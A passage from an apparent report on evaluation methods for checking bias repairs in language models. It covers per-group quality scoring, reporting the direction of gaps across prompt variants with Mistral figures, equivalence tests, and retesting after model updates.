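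The new tests should include some prompts where the feature being tested, such as the user's occupation, is relevant. A musician who asks about flying with a cello needs different advice from a surgeon with a small suitcase. If the repaired app gives both the same answer, the training has taught it to ignore occupation even when it matters.

Quality should be scored separately for each group, because a repair can close a gap by making results worse for the better-served group. Suppose the app used to find the cheapest suitable flight for 90% of caretakers and 70% of surgeons. After a repair, it finds that flight for 70% of both. The gap is gone, but only because caretakers get worse results. The penalty that Demir and colleagues add could produce this result, because it pushes the higher average down as well as the lower one up. They tracked general answer quality on prompts that mention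 no people, which wouldn't reveal a loss for one group.

The tester should report the direction of the gap for each version of the prompt to catch any reversal. After the edit, Mistral's gaps in the Meta test with names were −3.2, 0.9, −1.8 and 1.8 points under the four instructions. Their average of −0.6 makes the gap look smaller than it was under any single instruction. The tester should also run an equivalence test, with a margin of perhaps two points either way.

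A new version of the model needs another retest. An edit also needs new directions, because they come from the old version's activations.

None of these four papers follows a deployed service from a failed test through a repair to a retest. Most of the researchers in Demir and colleagues' team worked at Meta, but they repaired a small Qwen model rather than a Meta product. A change in a deployed model's behaviour doesn't by itself show that its developer fixed a bias, because a new release can change a model's preferences anyway, as Gemini 2.5 Flash's did in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop. A developer could support a claim to have repaired a model by publishing results for the old and new versions on the same prompts, including some that outsiders chose.
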